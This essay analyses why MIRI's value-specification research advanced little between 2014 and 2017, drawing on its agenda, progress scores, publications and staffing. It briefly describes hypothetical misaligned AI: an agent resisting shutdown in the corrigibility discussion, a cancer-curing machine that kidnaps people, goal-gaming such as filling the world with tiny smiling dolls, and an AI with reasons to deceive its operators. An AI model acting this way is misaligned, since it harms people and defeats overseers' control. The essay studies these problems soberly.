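# Why MIRI made little technical progress on value specification, 2014–2017

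## MIRI's 2014 agenda and the place of value specification in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers study how AI systems more intelligent than people could go wrong and how to build them so that they do not. In December 2014 it published a research agenda with three parts. The first, highly reliable agent design, is the theory of agents that reason and act as their makers intend. The second, error tolerance, covers designs that let people find and correct mistakes in a system. The third, value specification, is the problem of ensuring that a system pursues the right objectives.

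By MIRI's own account, value specification advanced little between 2014 and 2017. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, reported "limited progress" on it for the agenda's first full year, and added that value learning and related problems had been a low priority. Low priority may explain the slow progress, but other explanations conflict with this one. More effort should have produced more results if MIRI just had other things to do first, but it might have produced nothing if nobody knew how to state the problem.

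### The institute and its people

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He later came to think that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and the institute's work changed accordingly. It took its present name in January 2013, and from that year its main aim was to start a field of technical research on the danger. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and several open problems that almost nobody was free to work on. MIRI raised about $1.24 million that year and put most of its research effort into recruiting.

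Two of the recruits, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (Benja in the early papers), wrote the agenda. They joined as research fellows in April 2014. By then Fallenstein had attended four MIRI workshops and contributed to several results. Soares was newer. According to MIRI's announcement of the two hires, he had worked through much of the institute's course list in time for a workshop in December 2013. He went on to write MIRI's main paper on value learning, and soon afterwards gave up research to run the institute. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he announced in June 2015 that he had just succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director.

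Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in August 2015 and led its second agenda, the 2016 one on machine learning. Kaj Sotala, an outside research associate, wrote both papers that Malo Bourgon listed under value specification for 2015.

### Three questions

The agenda came out on 23 December 2014. It refers to six supporting papers, one for each of its research topics, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The original version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses the heading "The Value Learning Problem" for the part on goals. MIRI later renamed the agenda to distinguish it from the machine learning agenda. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses the heading "Value Specification" for the same part, which names the problem instead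 of the proposed method.

How can people build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an experiment from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a genetic algorithm the task of making an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Had they tested it on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, it could not have found this solution, and they would have had no warning of it. So testing is not enough, and the agenda has four topics in the theory of reliable agents:

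- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about consequences that follow from what one knows but that one lacks the computing power to work out.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance.

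Research on error tolerance aims to ensure that an agent helps people correct it, since its first version will contain mistakes. The main topic is corrigibility, the kind of reasoning that would lead an agent to treat itself as incomplete and possibly flawed. A small test case is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein also discuss agents with an incentive to have little impact on the world.

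The agenda has a single topic on how people can specify beneficial goals formally, value learning, which takes up a short part of the document. Soares and Fallenstein set out fifteen labelled problems, of which eight concern reliable agents, three concern error tolerance and four concern value specification.

### From writing values down to learning them

Suppose the work on reliability and error tolerance had succeeded, and someone asked a superintelligent machine to cure cancer. In the agenda's example, the machine does so by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping people as test subjects. The machine has not malfunctioned, because a reliable agent carries out the goal it has, and this goal doesn't rule out kidnapping. If the agent is also correctable, its operators can limit the damage by stopping it once they notice, but they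 still need a goal that rules out kidnapping. They meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", and the meaning of "bad" depends on culture and on knowledge that people share without spelling it out.

Adding a safety clause to the goal helps little. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) considers the narrower goal of finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming that human. This goal rules out none of the three crimes.

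Making the machine smarter would not help by itself either, because it could understand what its designers intended without sharing that intention. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is wrong. The designers would have to build the machine to act on what they intended.

Soares argues that they could not then write the goal out more carefully, and borrows a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the goal includes only *k* < *n* of them, a system that maximizes the goal will often drive the other variables to extreme values, because doing so does not lower its score. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible.

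Soares illustrates the problem with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then have a powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The goal depends on the number of happy-looking figures, not on their size or whether they have any moral worth, so the most efficient way to achieve it is to make a vast number of tiny mechanical dolls. If the goal is changed to require real humans, the system could drug them, and if drugs are banned, it could manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch rules out one method, but the system keeps searching for others. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

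Soares's argument concerns only systems that optimise very hard. He thought that building a system to optimise less hard was a promising idea, but he left it aside. He also assumed, without defending it in the paper, that human values are complex and fragile, so that leaving out one dimension can destroy most of the value. But others at MIRI shared his practical conclusion. Muehlhauser (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, called the direct specification of broad human preferences "impractical".

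Soares and Fallenstein proposed value learning, in which a system learns what to value from examples or from people's behaviour, because nobody can write the values out by hand. They compared the problem to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can realistically write a rule that picks out the cats, because no list of edges, colours and shapes covers them all, but programmers can write a system that learns to recognise cats from examples. The same indirect approach might work for values.

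The comparison holds only up to a point, as Soares saw. A cat recogniser sorts images, and a value learner has to sort outcomes, meaning possible future states of the world. It is not obvious what a labelled example of an outcome would even look like as data. Soares and Fallenstein broke the difficulty into four problems:

- Multi-level world-models: how can a system build, from what it senses, a model of the world at several levels of detail in which it can find the things that a goal refers to?
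- Ambiguity identification: how can a system detect distinctions that its training examples leave undecided, so that it can ask its operators about them?
- Operator modelling: how can a system model the people in charge of it so that their preferences can be read off the model, even as the model grows more accurate?
- Normative uncertainty: what should one do when one does not know what one ought to do?

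Normative uncertainty is the only one of the agenda's fifteen problems that carries the label "philosophical" instead of "technical".

### Solving a problem in principle

Unusually, MIRI's researchers judged their progress by whether they had found a solution in principle, meaning a procedure that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. They used chess as an example. It has had one since *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a machine could play the game.

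A machine could play chess perfectly by working through the full game tree, which contains every legal first move, every legal reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. The machine works backwards from those endings to the starting position, assigning a value to each position. If it is the machine's turn, the position gets the value of the best position it can move to, and if it is the opponent's turn, the value of the one that is worst for the machine. The tree is enormous, but *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this way of working, explains that it is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

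No computer can play chess by checking every possible line of play to the end. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) explains that about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, over a typical game of 40 pairs, make 10<sup>120</sup> lines. Shannon estimated that a machine checking a million of them a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, which is if anything an underestimate. His paper then discussed shortcuts, such as searching a smaller tree and scoring unfinished positions by counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

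The full search was still useful because it established what the shortcuts were meant to approximate. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. Someone who believed that could not have started on a practical program.

In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay from July 2015, MIRI used this idea to sort the problems of AI. Some have a solution in principle but still need a practical one. An example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn a numerical reward. Given enough computing power, a program could treat every possible program up to some size as a hypothesis about where the reward comes from, discard the hypotheses that contradict its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will earn the most reward. Other problems have no known solution even in principle, and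 MIRI chose to work on these. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, although the goal is far simpler than anything people value.

### Five explanations

At least five explanations for why MIRI made little progress on value specification are worth testing, and more than one could be true. For instance, MIRI might have given the problem low priority because nobody could formulate it. In that case, the low priority would be real but would explain little.

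One explanation is that MIRI deliberately put value specification behind the theory of reliable agents. The best support would be documents from 2014 and 2015 in which MIRI staff give it low priority and explain why, since reasons written down before the results were known can't be excuses made up afterward. It would count against this explanation if MIRI later raised the priority of value specification and still made no more progress.

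One possible explanation is that the problem had no formulation, even in principle. This explanation would be stronger if capable people, at MIRI and elsewhere, worked seriously on the problem and kept stopping at the same obstacle, and weaker if someone produced a formal definition that later researchers could build on. The lack of a solution in principle proves little, because MIRI chose its problems for lacking one. Logical uncertainty lacked one too, and Malo Bourgon reported "sizable progress" there in 2015. The explanation therefore needs evidence that value specification was harder for researchers to start working on than MIRI's other problems.

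MIRI's very small staff may explain the lack of progress. Evidence for this would include work that stopped for lack of people, or progress that followed new hires. But if the same few researchers produced results on other parts of the agenda in the same years, staff size cannot be the full explanation, and what they chose to work on matters more.

*MIRI expected machine learning researchers to take the problem up.* This claim is about what people at MIRI believed at the time, so statements from those years are better evidence than later recollections. Statements that others would neglect the problem would count against it. Whether other groups did take it up affects how reasonable the expectation was, not whether MIRI held it.

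MIRI turned to machine learning late and stopped that work early, which may explain why it made little progress on value specification. The 2016 machine learning agenda, led by Taylor (2016), has eight topics, and the first, inductive ambiguity identification, comes directly from the value specification section of the 2014 agenda. This explanation is stronger if results were accumulating when the work stopped and it stopped for an unrelated reason, such as people leaving. It is weaker if the researchers had enough time to work on the problem and gave up because they were making no progress.

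## MIRI's records of progress, publications and staff

For 2015, 2016 and 2017, Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each of five research areas, and MIRI later published a result beside each forecast. Both use the same scale, on which 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable.

Three of the five areas belong to highly reliable agent design: decision theory, Vingean reflection, and a joint area for logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (MIRI's name for learning about a world that contains the learner). The other two are error tolerance and value specification. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the scores for 2015 and 2016 and the forecasts for 2017, and its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the results for 2017.

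| Research area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Value specification never scored above 2. Soares expected limited progress for 2015, and progress was limited. He raised the forecast to 3 for 2016, when MIRI planned to put more effort into the area, and lowered it back to 1 for 2017. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who took over the forecasts in 2018, expected another 1 for that year.

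Error tolerance never scored above 2 either, which is more surprising. Soares twice forecast modest progress there, and MIRI twice made limited progress. Bourgon called corrigibility a "mid-level priority" for 2015, which put it above value specification, but it got the same score. Low priority therefore can't fully explain every weak area on the agenda.

### What a score means

MIRI scored each area by its largest result of the year, so ten modest results in decision theory would earn the same score of 3 as one. A score of 1 for value specification means that no result in the area stood out, though people may have done a fair amount of minor work there.

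The scores also depend on how large a result MIRI would expect in each area, so a 3 in decision theory and a 3 in error tolerance need not be equally important. They also don't measure how much of a problem remains, so a 5 for logical uncertainty doesn't mean that MIRI had nearly solved it.

Soares and Garrabrant, who judged the results, had done some of the work themselves. Garrabrant had led the research on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and Soares co-authored the paper. Logical induction was the main reason for the rating of 5 in 2016.

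In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with AI risk among its causes, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, and MIRI sent five. Technical advisers and outside academics reviewed them and found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers judged the five together to be about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. Logical induction was not yet written up, so only one adviser and one Open Philanthropy staff member assessed it, from a presentation.

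All five results concerned reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflective reasoning, so the reviewers had no work on value specification to judge. But they saw only "relatively limited progress" in the results MIRI was proudest of, and they probably would not have seen more in an area where MIRI itself reported limited progress.

The forecasts have a different weakness. Soares based them on how many hours researchers would put into an area and how easy he thought progress would be, but MIRI published only the combined number. A forecast of 1 could therefore mean that nobody would work on value specification, or that people would work on it and get nowhere. The difference matters because the low-priority explanation depends on the hours, while the explanation that the problem had no formulation depends on the difficulty.

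There is also some doubt about 2017, because the scores leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and MIRI began to keep more of its results private early that year. Any progress on values made in private would not show in the score.

### How value specification dropped out of the scores

MIRI's review of 2017 (2018) has no score for value specification. Garrabrant had sorted the agent foundations research into four new categories, and one of them, robust delegation, combined value learning with most of the work on error tolerance and Vingean reflection. Robust delegation scored 3 for 2015, 4 for 2016 and 4 for 2017.

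Those numbers are the same as Vingean reflection's scores in the table above, because the largest result in a category sets its score and Vingean reflection had the largest result each year. Anyone who read only the 2017 review could think that value learning had gone fairly well.

The merger also hides missed forecasts. For 2016, robust delegation has a forecast of 3 and a result of 4, but within it Vingean reflection beat its forecast by three points, while error tolerance fell two points short and value specification one. MIRI pointed this out in its plans for 2018, writing that the outcome "should count as multiple prediction failures". It also printed the scores under the old categories there, which is the only reason value specification has a score for 2017.

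One past forecast changed without explanation. MIRI's review of 2016 (2017) lists the 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty and naturalised induction as "sizable", and MIRI later twice gave it as 5. The review of 2017 lists it as 3, under the new name of embedded world-models. This is probably a copying error, since the forecast for 2015 was 3 and MIRI mentioned no edits except to the terminology. The change makes it look as if MIRI exceeded its forecast in 2016, when it only matched it. It has no effect on value specification.

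MIRI soon stopped forecasting. Its *2018 in review* (2019) explains that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and that MIRI could not easily predict what it would disclose in 2019.

### Publications in 2015

In June 2015 Soares called progress on the core technical problems "a very fuzzy metric". MIRI therefore also tracked simpler measures, such as how many papers and forum posts its researchers wrote.

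For 2015, Bourgon listed 21 items by research area. Seven report research from before 2015, and four are results that nobody had formally published.

| Research area | Items listed | New research from 2015 | Progress score for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
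| Value specification | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 21 items belong to reliable agent design. The count is slightly low for value specification, because Bourgon left Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* off that area's list. He listed the agenda's five other supporting papers under their own areas, but mentioned this one near the end of the same review, as a paper MIRI had published at a workshop in 2016. Including it would give value specification three items, as many as error tolerance, but still only one piece of new research, since the paper came out of the work on the agenda.

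The number of papers does not explain the scores, though, because a single paper could earn a 3 if its result was strong enough. Vingean reflection scored 3 with two items, one of them new. The new item was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on whether a reasoning system can trust another that reasons in the same way. They showed, with a computer-checked proof, how to specify an infinite chain of systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none can keep passing a task on for ever.

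The informal record also contained little on value specification. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts on their research forum in 2015. Bourgon referred readers to forum posts on each of the other four areas, but to none on value specification.

### Sotala's two papers

Sotala presented *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, the earlier of his two papers on the value specification list, at a workshop in 2015. The paper concerns ideas such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define formally but which an AI system may need to act on. In the abstract, which MIRI published, Sotala refers to evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. A machine built to use similar rules might therefore form similar concepts.

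The draft abstract confused some readers because it seemed to ask for a precise account of something that had none. In the discussion under his announcement, *My new paper*, Sotala explained that defining a concept requires necessary and sufficient criteria, but that one can build a system that learns the concept without them. He hoped the paper would help start a new subfield, but he also saw major obstacles: human thought depends on having a body, evolution has shaped it, people form many concepts socially, and someone would have to find a way to compare a machine's concepts with a person's.

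Sotala (2016) argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that others had proposed ways to learn human values without satisfactorily defining what human values are. The nearest thing to a definition was the economist's idea of preference, which takes the state of a person and of the world and returns the person's choice. This treats the person as a black box, which is convenient for economists because they can predict choices without knowing the reasons for them. Sotala thought that a value learner needs to know those reasons.

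One of his examples is a test in which small children see two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they know the rule. A machine that treated their choices as their preferences would infer that they want fewer treats.

Another example is how American law adapted to a new situation, the arrival of aircraft. The law once gave landowners everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After aircraft arrived, Congress made the airways public, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. Landowners lost little that they cared about, and everybody could fly. But a machine given only the old preference, that ownership should extend upwards without limit, could not have inferred that this change was good.

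Sotala took his own definition from reinforcement learning, where a reward is what a learner receives at a given moment and the value of a situation is the reward the learner can expect to reach from it. Evolution gave people rewards for things that used to help them survive and have children, such as food, play and curiosity. Sotala suggested that the brain groups situations into concepts partly by how they lead to reward, and that human values are concepts of this kind, which people come to prize for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept would encode at least part of its value. For instance, someone who was assaulted may become afraid just thinking about walking down the same street.

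A value learner using this definition would identify a person's sources of reward, map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. One danger is that the machine might rewrite the person's brain to make the person easy to please. To prevent this, Sotala proposed that the machine judge its own actions by the same standard and do nothing that the person's existing values would reject.

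He then assessed the proposal against eight criteria and acknowledged its shortcomings. It was not specific enough to make new predictions, so nobody could test it yet. It also did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, although he had faulted preference for the same failing.

MIRI's standard of a solution in principle is hard for Sotala's proposal to meet. Even with unlimited computing power, a programmer could not write the value learner, because its first step requires "a suitable definition of sources of reward". Sotala gave examples of such sources, such as pain, emotions and moral intuitions, but did not supply the definition. The paper presents a hypothesis in psychology and sketches how an engineer might use it, so a score of 1 for the year seems fair.

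### Whether the staff was too small

No full-time MIRI researcher appears on the 2015 list for value specification. MIRI had few researchers that year, beginning with three (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares) and ending with six. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March, Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Garrabrant in December, while Soares gave up research to run the institute. MIRI had at most about four researcher-years for an agenda with six topics, counting new researchers from the month they arrived and Soares until June.

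After its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI began to pay its research associates, who worked at other institutions and had mostly been volunteers. Bourgon named seven associates who contributed significantly that year, including Sotala and Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy produced a large body of work on logical uncertainty.

The team grew more slowly after that. In mid-2015 MIRI had set a goal of about ten core researchers, and by early 2017 it had seven, including assistants.

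The low total is unsurprising given how few people MIRI had, but it is harder to say why it did not have more. Money was part of the reason, though probably not the largest part. MIRI raised $1.58 million and spent $1.65 million in 2015, then raised $2.29 million and spent $1.75 million in 2016. In June 2015 Soares called the institute "talent-constrained", though he thought it could be short of money again by the end of the year if hiring went well.

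In 2016 MIRI could have hired more researchers with more money. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six of them, but gave $500,000 because it doubted the value of the agent foundations research. By 2017 money was no longer a serious limit. MIRI raised $5.85 million that year, much of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1 million.

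MIRI was also very selective in hiring. In a 2018 update, MIRI wrote that it used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste but could now relax this a little, because its newer projects gave researchers a clearer idea of what to do next than the agent foundations agenda had. At MIRI's public question session in October 2016, Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone who can think about difficult philosophical problems and pick out parts to formalise mathematically. Soares added that this person would also have their own view of what the whole solution requires and choose problems accordingly.

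Few people meet such a standard. It may also have affected which problems got attention, since a team that likes turning philosophy into mathematics will probably prefer problems where this already works. Logical uncertainty was one such problem, while the psychology of emotion that Sotala worked on was far from being one. But the standard did not exclude everyone with other interests. Taylor met it, and a year after joining she was leading an agenda that included value specification.

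In one clear case, MIRI lost a project because it could not find a person. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity awarded it $75,000 for research with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to MIRI, the post could not be filled in time and the project ended before it began. The project was about corrigibility, so its loss affected error tolerance rather than value specification. MIRI also spent years without the type theorist it wanted for a project on reasoning systems, but its work on reliable agent design still did well.

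The main problem with the staffing explanation is therefore that the same few people, in the same years, scored 5 in one area and 1 in another.

A small staff could produce that pattern by chance. In a team of six, one person with one good idea can determine which area does well. Garrabrant had an idea, on his walk to work according to Bourgon, that became logical induction. It also helped with Vingean reflection, where MIRI had seen no major advance for years and had planned to do less in 2016. The forecast for that area was 1 and the result was 4. If Garrabrant had been thinking about values instead, the table might show more progress on value specification.

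That explains the highest scores better than the lowest. Decision theory scored 3 every year without a breakthrough on that scale, because several people steadily produced smaller results. Value specification had no similar series of results. Nobody at MIRI got lucky with it, but hardly anyone was working on it in 2015 either.

MIRI also gave value specification a minor place in its plans for grant money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years for its agenda. The main aims of the proposal, which had Fallenstein as primary investigator, were better models of corrigible agents, foundations for agents that are part of their environment, and cooperation between agents. Value specification appears at the end, where the proposal mentions "initial steps" on several other problems, such as ontology identification,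 which is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a system's own model of the world.

The grant came to about $83,000 a year, a twentieth of what MIRI spent in 2015, so it can't have dictated MIRI's priorities, but it does record them. The same funder gave Sotala a separate grant of $20,000. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) lists that grant under another organisation, the Foundational Research Institute. Sotala was to review the literature and try using deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to teach machines moral concepts.

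More staff would have helped value specification only if MIRI had assigned some of them to it. By October 2016, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász had agreed to join as researchers, and Bourgon expected both to concentrate on agent foundations. He hoped the next couple of recruits would work on machine learning, where most of the value specification research then was. MIRI hired at least five research staff in 2017, but the people on the machine learning agenda moved to other projects that year. According to MIRI's 2017 fundraising post, by the end of the year its recent research had "focused heavily on open problems in decision theory" and on related questions about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Value specification scored 1, although MIRI had more money than ever and several new researchers.

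## MIRI's stated reasons for working on reliable agents first

MIRI's researchers explained at the time why they chose to work on reliable agents before value specification. They gave their reasons in the agenda, in *MIRI's Approach*, and at public question sessions in 2015 and 2016.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser made part of the case before the agenda existed, in a 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy with three people who doubted it: Holden Karnofsky, later the executive director of Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky argued that people who design a system for safety from the start know which parts need strict guarantees and which don't. He thought an ordinary statistical learner would do for vision, for example, but that the part that lets a system rewrite itself needs far more care, because a single error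 there could permanently change the system's purpose. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a powerful system that somebody had already built.

Muehlhauser had more practical reasons for technical research. Nobody else was doing it, and it attracted able people and academic interest more easily than research on strategy. Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built into a system from the start. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it.

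Yudkowsky's argument is about how an agent is built, so it applies whatever goal the agent has. The same is true of most of MIRI's later arguments for working on reliable agents first.

### How MIRI chose its problems

In July 2015 MIRI described a rule for finding research problems. Researchers ask what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had lots of computing power and the system's goals were very simple. If they are stuck even then, they are probably missing some basic idea, and MIRI expected such ideas to be useful however people eventually built advanced AI.

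The rule produced many more problems than three researchers could work on, so MIRI filtered them. In the revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein used four filters:

- Tractable: the problem is concrete, and researchers can make progress on it immediately.
- Uncrowded: few people are working on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already studying it.
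- Focused: a solution would help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.
- Unsafe to delegate: people can't leave the problem to an AI system. They could leave computer vision to one, since almost any capable system would want to see better. They couldn't leave corrigibility to a system that has reasons to deceive them.

The July 2015 essay has the same filters except focus. MIRI expected few people to object to these filters, but it expected more disagreement about the rule itself. It spent the rest of the essay defending the claim that simplified problems lead to useful ones.

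### Value learning and the four filters

Value learning does well on focus, because a system needs human values to be aligned but not to be intelligent. MIRI's researchers knew that logical uncertainty does worse. In June 2015 Soares said that a good formal theory of it would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner. He accepted this, saying he would rather have ten years until advanced AI, with systems built on solid foundations, than twenty years of which people spent nineteen on hacks and one on patches.

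It is harder to say whether value learning was uncrowded. Very few people worked on any part of AI alignment in 2014, but some problems in value learning were close to ordinary machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein noted that ambiguity identification was "not unique to value learning". Inverse reinforcement learning, which they called a good start on operator modelling, had come from mainstream AI research in 2000. MIRI could reasonably have expected other people to work on these problems.

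Value learning is already a form of delegation, because people give the machine the task of learning what they want. Soares and Fallenstein considered a similar shortcut for decision theory. People might build a machine that makes good enough decisions in areas where they trust it, then let it develop a better decision theory by working out how they would have wanted it to decide. They argued that nobody knew enough even for this indirect approach, and that delegating a task is risky until people understand exactly what the task is. The same argument applies to values, because people could leave many questions about what is good to a machine, but they would first have to design the method it uses to answer them.

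Value learning does badly on tractability. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that reliable agent design offered the largest number of currently tractable questions, and that error tolerance had also yielded "a number of tractable problems". They called a solution to value learning vital, but said only that they would review "attempts to start making progress".

Value specification had one more problem than error tolerance, so the number of problems can't explain this ranking. But normative uncertainty was a problem for philosophers, and multi-level world-models depended on the research into reliable agents. Soares said in June 2015 that finding a goal's objects in a changing world-model was "at least a little blocked" until people better understood how to build multi-level models.

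That is a reason to do some of the reliability research first, but it doesn't apply to all of value specification. For example, researchers can ask which distinctions a set of examples leaves unresolved without having a theory of logical uncertainty.

### What "very simple goals" leaves out

MIRI's rule removed much of value learning before any filter applied. *MIRI's Approach* describes an agent that models the world, predicts what would happen under various plans, and ranks the outcomes. Human values matter mainly at the ranking step. If the goal is as simple as making diamond, the agent ranks outcomes by finding the diamond in each predicted future and comparing the amounts.

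One of the four value specification problems remains after this simplification, because the agent still needs a world-model in which it can find carbon atoms. The other three no longer arise. The goal is defined exactly, so nobody has to look for ambiguities in a set of examples. The agent also doesn't have to infer its operators' preferences from a model of them, and there is no moral question to be uncertain about. MIRI made the simplification because realistic goals "raise a host of other difficulties" and it wanted to study the remaining difficulties separately.

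Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, made the same simplification in mathematical form. He described the whole problem of AI as taking a function *f*: *Q* → ℝ and finding an input that makes its output large. The input *q* encodes the agent's next action, and *f*(*q*) is how good the universe will be if the agent takes that action. A theory of logical uncertainty is needed to search for a good input, since the agent can't compute *f* for every action. Decision theory is needed to choose the right *f*, because "if the agent takes that action" can be understood in more than one way. Value specification would have to explain what "good" means, but Soares put the word in quotation marks and took its meaning as given.

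One could also simplify the challenge by assuming a perfectly reliable agent with unlimited computing power and asking how to give it a goal that people would be happy with. Value learning would then be the main problem left. MIRI mentioned a similar alternative in a note, which said that others had asked whether aligned AI could be reduced to predicting human behaviour reliably. The rule alone therefore doesn't favour reliable agents, because the result depends on which difficulty one assumes away. MIRI chose to assume away complicated goals.

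Taylor, who was already leading the machine learning agenda, described the rule a little differently at MIRI's question session in October 2016. She said that MIRI's researchers ask how they would achieve some outcome if they had some capability, such as an extremely powerful machine learning system. This version simplifies the capability but not the outcome, so value learning is still one of the problems to work on.

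### What MIRI said about value learning directly

Some readers had expected the agenda to say more about values. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein raised these readers' questions about why so much of it covered decision theory and logical uncertainty, and whether alignment research should focus "primarily on AI constraint or on value learning". They conceded that their topics could sound like general AI theory.

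Their defence was the argument from chess that practical methods need an ideal to approximate. Without one, people would have to judge real systems by intuition. They also feared that nobody would develop the theory in time, since existing ways of reasoning about actions might be good enough to build a very intelligent system but not a safe one. They expected the theory to make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, which the revised version changed to "markedly easier". It also drops the direct question and says only that a "more intuitive set of alignment problems" might put more emphasis on constraint or value learning.

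This is a good reason to do theory, but not a reason to prefer a theory of reasoning to a theory of values. If designers of a reliable agent need an ideal to approximate, so do designers of a value learner.

Someone asked Soares in June 2015 when the mathematics of logical uncertainty would be ready, and whether MIRI would then move to value learning. Soares disputed that sequence, saying that MIRI was splitting its time between all three parts of the agenda and that value learning was "only a fraction of the whole problem". But in another answer that day, he described MIRI's approach as imagining a system that makes diamond instead of pursuing "hard-to-describe values", seeing which problems were still unsolved, and trying to solve those first. Both answers can be true if MIRI spent some time on every part but most of it on reliable agents, which fits the list of work from 2015.

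His hopes for the next five years also left human values out. He wanted a theory of how to build a safe AI by brute force, and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one of the agenda's topics. In October 2016 he recalled the five big problems he had been tracking:

- reasoning well under logical uncertainty;
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is);
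- learning about an environment from inside it;
- identifying what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

One of the five problems, finding what a goal refers to, overlaps with value specification. But none of the five addresses where the goal comes from, and the decision theory problem assumes that somebody has already supplied a utility function.

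When a reader asked for MIRI's definition of intrinsic value, Soares answered that MIRI had none and that he didn't want anyone to write the answer in by hand. He was more optimistic about a system with "a few layers of indirection" that works out how to act as people intend.

In October 2016 a lawyer suggested that MIRI could use the law as a large record of human values. MIRI replied that its research was less about the lack of such a record than about how to design a system that, given one, would learn to act as intended. It also argued for putting corrigibility ahead of values, because people need a system to accept correction while it is still learning human values. A system that had finished learning them correctly would let people correct it anyway.

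MIRI's staff also doubted that the first advanced systems would need anything like a full account of human values. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Soares said in 2015 that the paper was fairly out of date, and that civilisation should be very mature before it handed control to such a system. In 2016, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called the idea a "vaguely plausible informal goal" for the very long run, and thought that the first systems should probably have much more limited capabilities. If he was right, people could postpone the hardest questions about values, but they would still need a way to specify a limited task, as the agenda's example of a machine that kidnaps people to cure cancer shows.

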